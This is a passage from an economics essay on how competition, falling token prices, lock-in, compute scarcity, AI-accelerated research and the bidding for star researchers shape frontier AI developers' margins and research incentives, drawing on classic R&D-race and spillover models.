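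Prices fall fastest for new abilities. When a model first reaches a given score, the cost of matching it falls by 66% a quarter, but two years later the rate is 32%. At the initial pace, a task that costs $1 when a model first manages it costs 34 cents after three months and 12 cents after six. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, the first weeks of a six-month lead are worth much more than the last.

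List prices for the most capable models can still rise. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That was 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), though the two models scored the same on the Intelligence Index. Astra scored higher on a separate index of programming tasks, where it used a third as many tokens as Sol and so cost about the same per task.

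The premium did not last long. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's index score at about 15% of the cost per task. Most of the saving came from Sol's token prices, which were a fifth of Astra's. OpenAI had undercut its own best model within eleven weeks, and priced the new Astra 20% below the old one.

Customers can pay much more for a few extra points. Meta's Muse Wonder scores 44 and costs $6.95 per task, about 50 times as much as Meta's Muse Ember, which scores 8 points lower. Open-weight models also cost money to run, and Ember is cheaper than some that score lower, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (33 at $0.60 per task) and GLM-5.3-Flash (28 at $0.58). Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading developers less than they seem to, because the leaders' own models keep getting cheaper at any given level of ability.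 That protects the leaders' sales, but not necessarily their profit on each sale.

### Falling cost and falling margin

A price can fall because the service costs less to supply or because competition forces the seller to accept a lower margin. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a job that costs it $6, a margin of 40%. If better chips and software cut its cost to 60 cents and it lowers its price to $1, the price falls by 90% and the margin is still 40%. If instead its cost stays at $6 and a competitor forces the price down to $7, the price falls by only 30%, but the margin drops to 14%.

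Even in the first case, the developer makes 40 cents per job rather than $4, so it needs ten times as many jobs to earn the same profit. Narayanan and Kapur worry about the margin, but they do not count falling token prices as evidence against the developers' business, because they think demand may well grow by more than enough to compensate.

Published prices aren't enough to tell which of the two is happening. Economist Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have allowed AI companies to sell at a loss, so part of the recorded fall may be a subsidy. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin at 11% in the third quarter of 2026, so by that measure Anthropic, at least, was covering its costs. But a company-wide margin combines the profit on inference with spending on the next model, and the theory's prediction is only about inference.

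### What happened to earlier infrastructure

Narayanan and Kapur compare AI with six industries that needed heavy investment: railways, electricity, telecoms, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and aviation. In most of them, the companies that built the infrastructure kept little of the value it created. Fibre-optic capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years around the late 1990s, prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of market value disappeared. Airlines typically make net margins of 2% to 4%. High profits early in a build-out are poor evidence about the long run. American railways earned an estimated 15% a year until 1860, while demand exceeded capacity, but many went bankrupt once capacity caught up.

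Two of the six industries escaped price competition. Cloud companies locked customers in with managed services, charges for moving data out and contracts with spending commitments. Chip manufacturing did so through TSMC's near-monopoly.

Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan's at Princeton, disputes the lesson. He thinks regulation was the main reason railways, electricity companies and telecoms could not keep more of the value they created. If he is right, AI developers, whose prices no regulator sets, could do better than the railways did. His explanation is hard to test against the historical cases because these industries often faced both regulators and competitors. The fibre crash seems to have resulted more from overbuilding than from price control. Narayanan and Kapur respond that Bertrand's theory gives a second reason to expect thin margins. Their forecast therefore depends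 on how long compute stays scarce and models stay alike.

### Moving into products

Business software has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades. Copying it costs almost nothing, customers find it hard to leave, and a program can stay useful long enough to spread its development cost over many years. A frontier model sold as plain inference has none of these advantages, since every answer uses compute, customers can easily leave, and a better model soon replaces it. Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to respond by moving "up the stack", from selling tokens to selling products, services and eventually agents that do an employee's work. Developers that do this still pay for compute, but they can make it harder for customers to leave.

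The most promising way to gain a lasting advantage is to become part of a customer's routine, so that switching means rebuilding what the assistant has stored. OpenAI's Company Knowledge and Anthropic's Claude Cowork are early attempts. Established software suppliers such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP already hold much of the data a company would want its assistant to use. A developer could get around them by controlling the software that coordinates agents across their systems. However, open standards could make that software easy to replace, in which case customers and the firms that set up their agents would keep the value.

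Developers already create some switching costs through multi-year agreements, prepaid credits and discounts for committed spending. But experienced buyers ask for the right to move their data, and competition authorities can easily see how such contracts discourage switching. Bundling gives a stronger advantage to Microsoft and Google, which can add their Copilot and Gemini assistants to office software that customers already pay for. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable suite.

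Habit is harder to measure. Employees learn one company's tools and may lose the skill of working without them. Users can also grow attached to a model's personality. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested and the company had to bring it back. Buyers of writing or advice may be unable to judge its quality even after receiving it, so they may stay with a supplier they trust, as people do with lawyers.

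AI developers have almost no other lasting advantages yet. Windows became more valuable as more people wrote programs for it, but OpenAI's store for customized chatbots had no such effect, and Anthropic's plugins add too little to keep customers from leaving. Businesses have mostly refused to let developers train models on their private data. Charging for results, such as a fee for each resolved customer complaint, could let a developer keep more of the value it creates once customers find it hard to switch. But it would also tempt suppliers to close complaints without resolving them, and customers to combine several problems into one complaint.

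Agents could create the strongest lock-in. Anthropic launched Claude Tag in June 2026 as something close to a digital colleague. An agent that works with every team in a company would pick up knowledge that nobody has written down, and the company would lose that knowledge if it replaced the agent. Companies can see this danger, so Narayanan and Kapur expect more resistance to agents than to any other product.

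The strongest lasting advantages today belong mainly to Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's, as one would expect if many of its customers could still leave. Economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo doubt that developers will succeed in moving into applications, and expect the profits to go to hardware suppliers and to the companies that use the models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that frontier developers will let their API businesses decline to protect products with higher margins.

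### Openness as a way to keep customers

A developer can also influence switching costs by choosing how much to publish. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice in a two-period model with three companies. An established developer sets a licence fee and decides how open to be, from basic documentation to downloadable weights. A second company, the deployer, adapts the developer's model for an application. In the second period, a competing developer enters and the deployer chooses between the two developers' models.

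Once a deployer has used the first model, adapting it again is cheaper because the deployer's staff have learned where it fails and how to get good results from it. Openness makes the model cheaper to adapt from the start, which encourages use. But it also makes switching easier, because the deployer can reuse some of the published tools with the competitor's model.

Suppose both developers charge the same fee, and adapting either model in the second period would cost the deployer $100,000 before any savings. Experience with the established developer's model saves the deployer $30,000, so staying costs $70,000. If full openness by the established developer saves the deployer $40,000 on the competitor's model, the deployer will switch, because adapting that model costs only $60,000. The established developer can keep the deployer by publishing half as much, which reduces the saving on the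 competitor's model to $20,000 and raises the cost of adapting it to $80,000.

Alternatively, the developer can charge less in the first period. The deployer then uses the model more and gains enough experience to save, say, $36,000. Staying costs the deployer $64,000. If the developer publishes 80% of what it could, switching would cost $68,000, so the developer still keeps the customer.

Xu and colleagues find that the best strategy depends on how much experience helps:

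- *Harvest*: if experience helps little, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer go in the second period.
- *Defend*: if it helps more, the developer keeps the high fee but publishes less.
- *Dominate*: if it helps a great deal, the developer charges a low fee and publishes more again, though not everything.

A law that requires full openness can therefore backfire. In the example, switching would now cost $60,000, and the deployer would leave even after a period of low fees. With no reason to keep its fee low, the developer raises it, and the deployer may adapt and use the model less in the first period. Xu and colleagues call this an *openness trap* when the loss in the first period exceeds the benefit of cheaper switching in the second. The trap can disappear if the deployer can take its experience to another model, because the developer then has more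 trouble keeping the customer in the first place.

The model also applies to developers that move into applications. If the developer and the deployer merge, the fee between them disappears and they invest more in adaptation, but they give up the chance to use a competitor's model. Customers gain from the merger when experience matters a lot and can lose when it matters little.

Xu and colleagues hold model quality fixed, which is a strong assumption in a market where new models arrive every few weeks. A much better model could easily be worth more than the savings from experience. Meta's retreat from open models, which included offering Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights, looks like a move from Harvest to Defend, but Meta may have had other reasons.

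### Scarce compute

The newsletter SemiAnalysis argues that AI developers can keep high gross margins because compute is scarce. To see why, suppose each company in the Bertrand example can supply only 600 of the 1,000 million tokens that customers want, and customers will pay up to $10 per million. If B charges $2, it sells all it can, and A can still sell the remaining 400 at $10 and make a $3,200 profit. A therefore has no reason to cut its price to $2. If each company can supply only 400, both can charge $10 and sell everything they have.

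Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. Narayanan and Kapur accept that there may be a shortage but expect new data centres and more efficient software to end it. They may be right eventually, but the shortage could last for the next few years because demand is growing too.

Developers may not keep the profit from scarcity, because chip makers and cloud companies can raise their prices too. A developer that rents compute at current rates may lose much of its gain to them, while one that fixed its costs in an earlier long-term contract, or owns its chips, would keep more. OpenAI also cut several prices during the shortage. Cheaper inference may explain those cuts, but limited capacity did not stop developers from competing on price.

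### AI that speeds up AI research

Leads could also become longer. A developer that uses its best model for research may build the next one sooner, use that one to work faster still, and extend its lead over competitors that have only older models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing for its share sale as putting this process, which the company calls "closing the loop", at the core of its business plan. In his summary, Anthropic claims that it will lose to competitors if it fails to do this. A company selling shares has reason to promote its plans and to disclose what could ruin them, so the filing is better evidence of what Anthropic intends than of whether leads will lengthen.

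The best evidence on whether research is already accelerating comes from the evaluation group METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They studied internal data on models, compute and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

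METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

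A faster pace does not necessarily mean a longer lead. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another and AI then doubles the speed of research:

- If both speed up at once, perhaps because they can use the same models, the follower makes up the six months of progress in three. The lead becomes shorter.
- If the follower speeds up only when it reaches the level at which the leader did, it stays six months behind. Those six months now contain twice as much progress, so customers see a bigger difference between the products.
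- If only the leader speeds up, it makes 24 months of progress in a year while the follower makes 12. The gap grows from six months of work at the old pace to 18.

Much therefore depends on whether developers keep their best research models to themselves. METR studied only one company, so its findings cannot show which of these cases applies. Anthropic had not opened a clear lead on public benchmarks by mid-November. Its Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Intelligence Index, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, having just overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (59). These rankings leave out models that outsiders cannot test.

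Anthropic seems to think that some of its advantage depends on secrecy. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that the information could speed up other developers. If the advantage does depend on secrecy, it could shrink when researchers change employers or competitors work out the same methods.

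METR found no obvious bottleneck to research accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, less than a year away, though he notes that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Narayanan and Kapur consider a sudden jump that leaves one developer far ahead highly implausible. Their forecast of thin margins could still hold under much faster research if several developers sped up together, but it would fail if one could keep the improvement to itself.

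## What competition does to the incentive to invest in research

Companies decide how much to spend on research by comparing its cost with the extra profit they expect from it. Competition can raise that profit, because a company that falls behind loses customers, or lower it, because rivals soon copy whatever succeeds. Economists have modeled both effects since the 1960s, mostly with manufacturing in mind, and their conclusions depend on what they assume about the reward.

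### What an inventor can keep

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated research as the production of information, which costs a lot to discover but little to pass on. Information does the most good if everyone can use it for free, but then nobody has a commercial reason to discover it. It is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay for it.

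Patents solve only part of this problem. In Arrow's example, an inventor discovers through elaborate tests that a certain metal resists heat. A patent might let him charge people who use the metal for that purpose. But a second inventor who reads the result and tests related metals is also using the discovery, and no workable patent law could let him charge her and everyone who builds on her work. Arrow added that employees spread information when they change firms.

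Research is also risky, and a company can't easily insure against failure, because a policy that paid out for failed projects would weaken the incentive to succeed. A large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer, though Arrow thought this an imperfect solution. He concluded that private companies would invest too little in research, especially basic research. The results of basic research are mainly useful for further research, so a company profits from them only if it keeps others from using them, which slows everyone's work.

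Arrow then set leakage aside and asked whether an invention is worth more in a competitive industry or to a monopolist. Suppose a service costs $60 a unit to supply, and customers buy 40 units at that price and one fewer for every dollar above it. Someone finds a way to supply it for $50. In a competitive industry, the price would have been $60, so the inventor can charge suppliers a royalty of $10 a unit and earn $400. A monopolist would already have been charging $80 and earning $400 on 20 units. With the new method it would charge $75 and earn $625, but $400 of that replaces its old profit, so the invention is worth only $225 to it.

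Arrow considered a temporary monopoly closer to competition than to monopoly if newcomers could end it with their own inventions. That describes frontier developers fairly well. OpenAI undercut its own GPT-6 Astra within eleven weeks. A secure monopolist would have had less reason to do that, but OpenAI would probably have lost many of those sales to rivals anyway.

Joseph Schumpeter, an economist of the generation before Arrow's, had argued that large firms offer research a more stable platform and that perfect competition is not necessarily the most efficient arrangement, according to a summary by the economist Gilbert. Arrow accepted one version of this argument, that a monopolist might keep more of an invention's value than a competitor could. His own calculation leaves out this advantage because it assumes that the inventor can collect every royalty.

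### Races to be first

In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) modelled research as a race. Several identical companies each pay for research at the start, and a company that pays more is likely to finish earlier. The first to finish takes the whole prize. If *V* is the value of the prize on the day a company wins it, a company that spends *x* expects a profit of

$$\frac{hV}{a+h+r}-x$$

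Here *h* is the rate of success that the company's spending buys, *a* is the combined rate of its rivals, and *r* is the interest rate. Adding rivals raises *a*, which makes each company's spending less likely to pay off, so each spends less. The first success still comes sooner than it would with one company. If a company working alone would need four years on average, and each of two rivals, spending less, would need five, the faster of the two finishes after two and a half years on average.

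Lee and Wilde (1980), in an article also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed how the companies pay. Apart from a fixed entry cost *F*, each company now pays *x* per period and stops as soon as anyone succeeds:

$$\frac{hV-x}{a+h+r}-F$$

In this version, each company spends more on research when others join. Rivals still reduce its chance of winning, but they also shorten how long it has to pay for research. With rivals, faster research can also determine whether the company gets the prize at all, rather than only how soon.

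AI developers have both upfront and running costs. A multi-year compute commitment resembles Loury's payment at the start, while salaries and chips rented by the hour are closer to Lee and Wilde's running costs. More rivals should therefore make a developer warier of long contracts but lead it to use its existing staff and chips more intensively. Developers still sign very large contracts, perhaps because they can also use the capacity to serve customers.

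In both versions, the companies together spend more than would be best for society if the prize were the only benefit, because each counts its own improved chance of winning but ignores the chances it takes from the others.

### A contest with four developers

A contest model makes the size of this effect easy to calculate. Suppose four equal developers compete for a prize of $100 million, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. With *n* developers, each spends

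$$\frac{n-1}{n^2}\times(\text{payoff from winning}-\text{payoff from losing})$$

With four developers, the fraction is 3/16. Each spends $18.75 million, for a total of $75 million, and none can do better by changing its budget. A developer that spent another $1 million would raise its chance of winning from 25% to 25.99%, a gain worth slightly less than the extra spending. One that spent $1 million less would lose slightly more than it saved.

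Each developer expects to win $25 million on average and so to make $6.25 million after costs. With two developers, each would spend $25 million, for a total of $50 million. With ten, each would spend $9 million, for a total of $90 million. As in Loury's race, adding developers reduces what each one spends but raises the total.

If 30% of the prize leaks equally to the three losers, perhaps because they copy the winner's method, the winner gets $70 million and each loser gets $10 million. With a gap of $60 million between winning and losing, each developer spends $11.25 million and the total falls to $45 million. Leakage reduces spending because developers base their spending on this gap, and leakage both lowers the winner's payoff and raises the losers'. If the same $30 million went to customers through lower prices, the losers would get nothing, the gap would be $70 million and total spending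 would be $52.5 million.

Whether the drop in research spending from $75 million to $45 million is an improvement depends on what the spending would have bought. If the prize is $100 million whatever the developers do, the drop is a pure saving. This could happen if they were only competing over which of four near-identical models a fixed group of customers would use. But if each $1 million of research also gives customers $2 million of benefits that developers can't charge for, the leak saves developers $30 million and customers lose $60 million, so society is $30 million worse off.

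### Research that rivals can use

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, studied research that always creates something. Two companies first choose how much research to do and then how much to sell. If one company's research cuts its own cost by $1 per unit, it also cuts the other's cost by β dollars, where β is the share that leaks. When each company decides alone, its research cuts its own cost by

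$$x^*=\frac{(a-A)(2-\beta)}{4.5\,b\gamma-(2-\beta)(1+\beta)}$$

The term *a − A* is the difference between the highest price any customer would pay and the original cost per unit. The price falls by *b* for each extra unit sold, and γ measures how steeply the cost of research rises. The table shows how many dollars each company's research takes off its own unit cost when *a − A* = 60, *b* = 1 and γ = 4.

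| Who decides | 20% leaks | 80% leaks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each company alone | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| Both together on research, separately on sales | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| Both together on research and sales | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| A planner maximizing the benefit to society | 11.0 | 22.7 |

More leakage makes research more valuable to society, because two companies can use each result, but companies that choose their research spending independently then do less research. They do too little even when only 20% leaks. Loury found the opposite, that companies spend too much, because part of the spending in a race only changes who wins, whereas research here always lowers someone's costs.

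Two companies do more research when they plan it together than when they plan it separately if over half of the benefit leaks from one to the other. Above that level, one company's research increases the other's sales, and a joint plan takes account of that. Below it, research reduces the other's sales, so companies planning together would cut back. The 1988 article ranked the arrangements wrongly for low leakage, which d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected in an erratum of the same title. In the corrected ranking, companies that decide alone come closest to the best amount of research when 40% or less leaks. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also noted that general, early-stage research is likely to leak more than the development of specific products. Their argument for cooperation is therefore strongest for the kind of work that Arrow expected companies to neglect.

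Copying costs nothing in this model, but in practice a company needs people who can understand, repeat and adapt a rival's result. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that companies do research partly to gain this ability, and that spillovers can therefore increase research in an industry. Their regressions supported the view that the ease of learning affects how companies respond to other incentives to do research.

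Suppose rivals' published methods would save a developer $100 million if it could use all of them. A research team costing $10 million can use 20% of them, and one costing $30 million can use 60%. The larger team costs $20 million more and saves $40 million more, even if it never discovers anything. If rivals published only half as much, the larger team would save just $20 million more, so the developer would gain nothing by expanding. The savings from using rivals' methods may partly explain why MiniMax and Z.ai spend so much on experiments.

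Aghion and Jaravel (2015) point out in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that Cohen and Levinthal compared research with and without spillovers. Companies may do more research because they can learn from each other, but still do less than would be best for society, since they ignore the benefit to others.

Jovanovic and Wang (2020) concluded in *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights* that innovators should get only partial protection against leakage, because companies crowd the meetings where ideas pass between them. They based this on a model of how ideas spread through an industry, which they fitted to the early years of the car and personal computer industries.

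### Level rivals and laggards

In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) combined the two effects of competition in one model. Each industry has two companies, which are either level or one step apart. Suppose a leader earns 100 and a laggard nothing. If two level companies avoid undercutting each other, they earn 40 each, and getting ahead is worth an extra 60. If fierce price competition cuts their profit to 10 each, getting ahead is worth an extra 90, so each does more research to escape that competition.

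Competition has the opposite effect on a laggard. Catching up raises the laggard's profit from nothing to 40 when competition is weak, but only to 10 when it is fierce, so the laggard does less research when competition is fierce.

The total effect depends on how many industries are level. When competition is weak, level companies have little reason to move ahead, so most industries stay level, and more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is strong, laggards have little reason to catch up, so most industries stay uneven, and more competition slows innovation down. Plotting innovation against competition can therefore give an inverted U. The rates of research are

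$$n_0=\sqrt{h^2+2\Delta\pi_1}-h \qquad\text{and}\qquad n_{-1}=\sqrt{h^2+n_0^2+2\pi_1}-h-n_0$$

for a level company and a laggard respectively. In these formulas, *h* is the rate at which a laggard catches up by copying for free, π₁ is a leader's profit, and Δ measures competition from 0.5 (weakest) to 1 (fiercest). With *h* = 0.3 and π₁ = 0.5, going from the weakest to the fiercest competition raises a level company's rate from 0.47 to 0.74 and lowers a laggard's from 0.38 to 0.24. Total innovation is 0.79 at both extremes and peaks at 0.80 in between. The hump can be very shallow even when competition strongly affects each company.

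Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition as 1 minus the average profit margin after the cost of capital, so 1 meant no profit above cost. Innovation peaked at a competition level of about 0.95, close to the median, so the data covered both sides of the peak.

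Innovation can also change the amount of competition, for example when a successful company drives out its rivals. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in competition that came from privatizations, the European single market and the decisions of Britain's competition authority, and still found an inverted U. They found the same shape when they measured research spending instead of patents, but it was not statistically significant in that smaller sample. Industries with more evenly matched companies innovated more at every level of competition, and their inverted U was steeper.

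The top frontier AI developers seem closely matched, with a few points separating the best models, but the gaps seem wider further down. Tougher competition should therefore push the leaders to do more research and discourage developers that are far behind.

### The length of the lead

These models mostly compare profits before and after an advance, but a developer also has to consider how long the extra profit will last. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would bring in an extra $10 million a month until rivals match it. The project breaks even after ten months. With a 24-month lead, the developer earns an extra $240 million and nets $140 million. With a six-month lead, it would earn only $60 million, a net loss of $40 million, so it turns the project down.

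If the project is worth $15 million a month to the developer and its customers together, and stays useful for five years, its total value to society is $900 million however long the developer's lead lasts. A shorter lead shifts more of that value to customers once the project exists, but it can also deter the developer from investing in the first place, in which case no one gets the $900 million.

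A cheaper project costing $30 million could still go ahead, because it would earn back twice that within six months. Short leads therefore encourage developers to choose small improvements over large ones, even if the large ones would be a better use of money for society.

With slow projects, there is also more time in which a rival may finish first. If only the first developer to complete the $100 million project would gain a 24-month lead, a developer needs at least a 42% chance of finishing first for the project to break even. Over three years of work, researchers may leave for competitors and rivals may find another route to the same result, so the chance of finishing first could easily be lower than for a six-month project.

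Profit may also shrink during the lead. Suppose the extra $10 million a month falls by two-thirds every quarter, because some customers choose weaker but cheaper models. The developer then earns $30 million in the first quarter, $10 million in the second and about $3 million in the third. It would never earn more than $45 million in total, so even a permanent lead would not pay for the project.

### Spillovers and business stealing in company data

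Companies may do more research than is good for society if it mainly takes customers from rivals, as in an arms race. They do too little if it mainly gives other companies useful knowledge.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, set out to separate knowledge spillovers from business stealing using many years of data on US firms. Companies with similar technology do not always sell to the same customers, and vice versa. Knowledge should spread mainly between companies with similar technology, while business stealing should occur mainly between companies that sell to the same customers.

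A promising new technology can make many companies increase their research at once, so a simple correlation would be misleading. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper for some companies for reasons unrelated to scientific opportunity. They found that technology spillovers were much larger than business stealing, and that gross social returns to research were at least twice the private returns. If a company earned $20 a year from an extra $100 of research, society as a whole would earn at least $40.

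Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data by 15 years, to 2015. Spillovers were about as large as in the mid-1980s, but the ratio of social to private returns had risen from about 3 to about 4. This means a company kept about a quarter of the value created by the last dollar it spent on research, down from about a third.

These are averages across many industries. Frontier AI developers are unusual in that they use very similar technology and sell to many of the same customers, so spillovers and business stealing should both be large, and the average ratio is weak evidence of which is larger for them. Bloom and colleagues also found that small firms' research had lower social returns, because small firms tended to work in technological niches. That may not hold for a small AI developer that publishes a general method, which the largest companies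 can use straight away.

### What to expect from AI developers

Theory suggests that frontier developers will spend heavily on work that earns money before rivals copy it. The clearest example is the next training run, which can bring in revenue within months. Product improvements should also attract investment, especially if they make it harder for customers to leave. A method that needs a lot of compute is a safer investment than one that works just as well with little compute, because fewer rivals can use it even after they learn how it works.

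Research that others can easily use and that is slow to earn a return, such as a general explanation of why a training method works, is the most likely to be underfunded. Each developer would rather read a competitor's explanation than pay for its own. Some of this work will still happen, because a developer may publish an explanation to attract researchers or need it for its own products. By Cohen and Levinthal's argument, a developer that stopped doing research would also soon be unable to use what it read, so it can't rely entirely on competitors' work.

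The obvious response is to publish less. A developer that does so keeps more of the value of its research and has more reason to do it, but fewer people can build on the results. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's example, reducing leakage from 80% to 20% makes each company, acting alone, do 50% more research. Yet each company's costs fall by about $8.20 per unit at either level of leakage, because the extra research only replaces what the companies no longer learn from each other.

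Formal work from 2026 on AI developers divides along the same lines as the older theory. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a race like Loury's, as does Raman and colleagues' leaderboard contest, where one developer's win is another's loss. *Power Couple?* is closer to d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model because its developers first invest and then compete for sales.

### Where the models fit AI badly

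AI developers compete again with every release, whereas the competition in race models ends when one firm wins. Developers that don't come first can still earn revenue from their models, and their research may help them win the next round. Losing therefore does them less harm than it would in Loury's race, unless they fall so far behind that they can no longer raise money.

A six-month lead could also be worth far more than six months of extra profit if a better model speeds up research on the next one. The $100 million project in the earlier example would then pay for itself if it increased later profits by just over $40 million. This would favour work that makes AI better at research, and other slow projects would have to compete with it for the same people and compute.

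Contest models treat the losers' spending as lost, but much of an AI developer's spending is on compute, and a company whose training run fails can use the same chips to serve customers. Economists also usually treat the leakage of research to competitors as fixed, although developers influence it by choosing how much to publish, whether to release a model's weights and who may use the model. In 1990, D'Aspremont and Jacquemin suggested that later models should explain the leakage rate rather than assume it.

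Aghion and colleagues assume in their model that a company one step ahead stops doing research, because a further advance would let its rival copy the previous step automatically. Leading AI developers keep doing research, so the model fits them badly in this respect too. Under the model, gaps between companies should also widen as competition increases. The British data fit this prediction, but on LM Arena the gaps narrowed while more developers joined. The model's measure of competition is also hard to apply to AI, because a company that sells at a loss to win customers would score above 1, the value that represents perfect competition.

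Arrow's idea of a corporation that insures itself by running many small projects fits Google much better than OpenAI or Anthropic, where a single generation of models can make up a large part of the business. Google can survive more failed projects, but it has more existing profit to protect. The people who run these companies also care about scientific prestige and what AI does to the world. Arrow thought such motives were important in universities and government, which did most of the basic research of his day. At an AI developer, these motives could keep a project going after the expected profit no longer justified it, as long as investors were willing to fund it.

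## How researchers' pay is set and where researchers move

Frontier developers want to fund their next training run more than any other research, but few people have the experience to plan one. Developers bid against each other for these people, and the pay they offer depends largely on how much compute the person will help them use.

### Why pay follows compute

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute and a researcher makes that compute 1% more productive. Without the researcher, the developer would have to buy another $100 million of compute to get the same results, so the researcher is worth up to $100 million a year. At a developer with a $500 million compute budget, the same improvement is worth at most $5 million a year. The value may be lower in both cases, because colleagues might have found some of the improvements anyway.

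A $10 billion budget is no longer unusual. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to the research firm Sacra. Part of that went to serving customers, which a more efficient model also makes cheaper. Ten years earlier, OpenAI's largest expense was people. Then a nonprofit, it reported in a tax filing that it spent $11 million in its first year, including over $7 million on salaries and benefits, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million*. One top researcher received more than $1.9 million in 2016.

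Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has defended high pay by arguing that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do whatever it takes to hire the "50 or 70" best researchers (quoted in Siegler). Paying sixty researchers $75 million a year each would cost $4.5 billion annually. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that $100 million could be reasonable for a star at Meta, which made a profit of $62.4 billion in 2024. Comparing pay with compute spending or profit shows that Meta can afford it, but Meta would still lose money by paying $75 million for work worth $10 million. A better argument is that researchers' work becomes more valuable as the compute budget grows.

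Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) explains why hiring several good researchers for the price of one star often fails, using what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. Small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and extra people can't make up for lower quality.

In Epoch AI's example, a developer has enough compute for ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher learns something useful from two of them, and a star researcher from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't produce the third result, because the developer has no compute for more experiments and those researchers lack the judgement to get more out of the same ten. The extra result can improve a product with almost a billion users.

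Epoch AI's rough estimates of annual pay range from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for a few stars, with most researchers at a frontier developer earning around $1 million. If the superstar effect explains much of this gap, the stars may be only slightly better than their colleagues. Nobody has a good way to measure how much better they are. Epoch AI adds that developers may overestimate how much the best researchers matter. Another star is worth less to a company that already employs several.

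### Rival bids and what a recruit knows

The share of a researcher's value that goes to the researcher depends on who else is bidding. If company A values a researcher at $100 million a year and company B at $80 million, B will bid up to $80 million, so A has to pay at least that. If A were the only bidder, it might hire the same person for slightly more than their next-best job pays, perhaps $1 million. Pay can therefore jump when a second company acquires enough compute to use the same skill, even if the researcher is no better than before.

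A company may also pay to keep a researcher from joining a rival. If the researcher would help B take $15 million of A's profit, A is willing to pay up to $115 million instead of $100 million. If B would lose $25 million when A hires the researcher, B is willing to pay up to $105 million instead of $80 million. A still wins, but it pays at least $105 million for work worth $100 million to it, because losing the researcher to B would have cost it $15 million. The researcher is no more productive than before, so the extra $25 million is a transfer from A's shareholders to the researcher.

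A recruit's knowledge of unpublished results is also worth money. A recruit who knows of five failed experiments that would each cost $20 million to repeat could save the new employer up to $100 million. The saving comes only once, and the knowledge loses value as other developers run similar experiments. The new employer therefore has a reason to pay a large sum at the start, and the old employer has a reason to delay the move. DeepMind has done so with non-compete clauses of six to 12 months, according to Fortune (2025).

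A company that recruits from a competitor can end up in court over whether it was also seeking the competitor's secrets. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates.

### The hiring round of 2025

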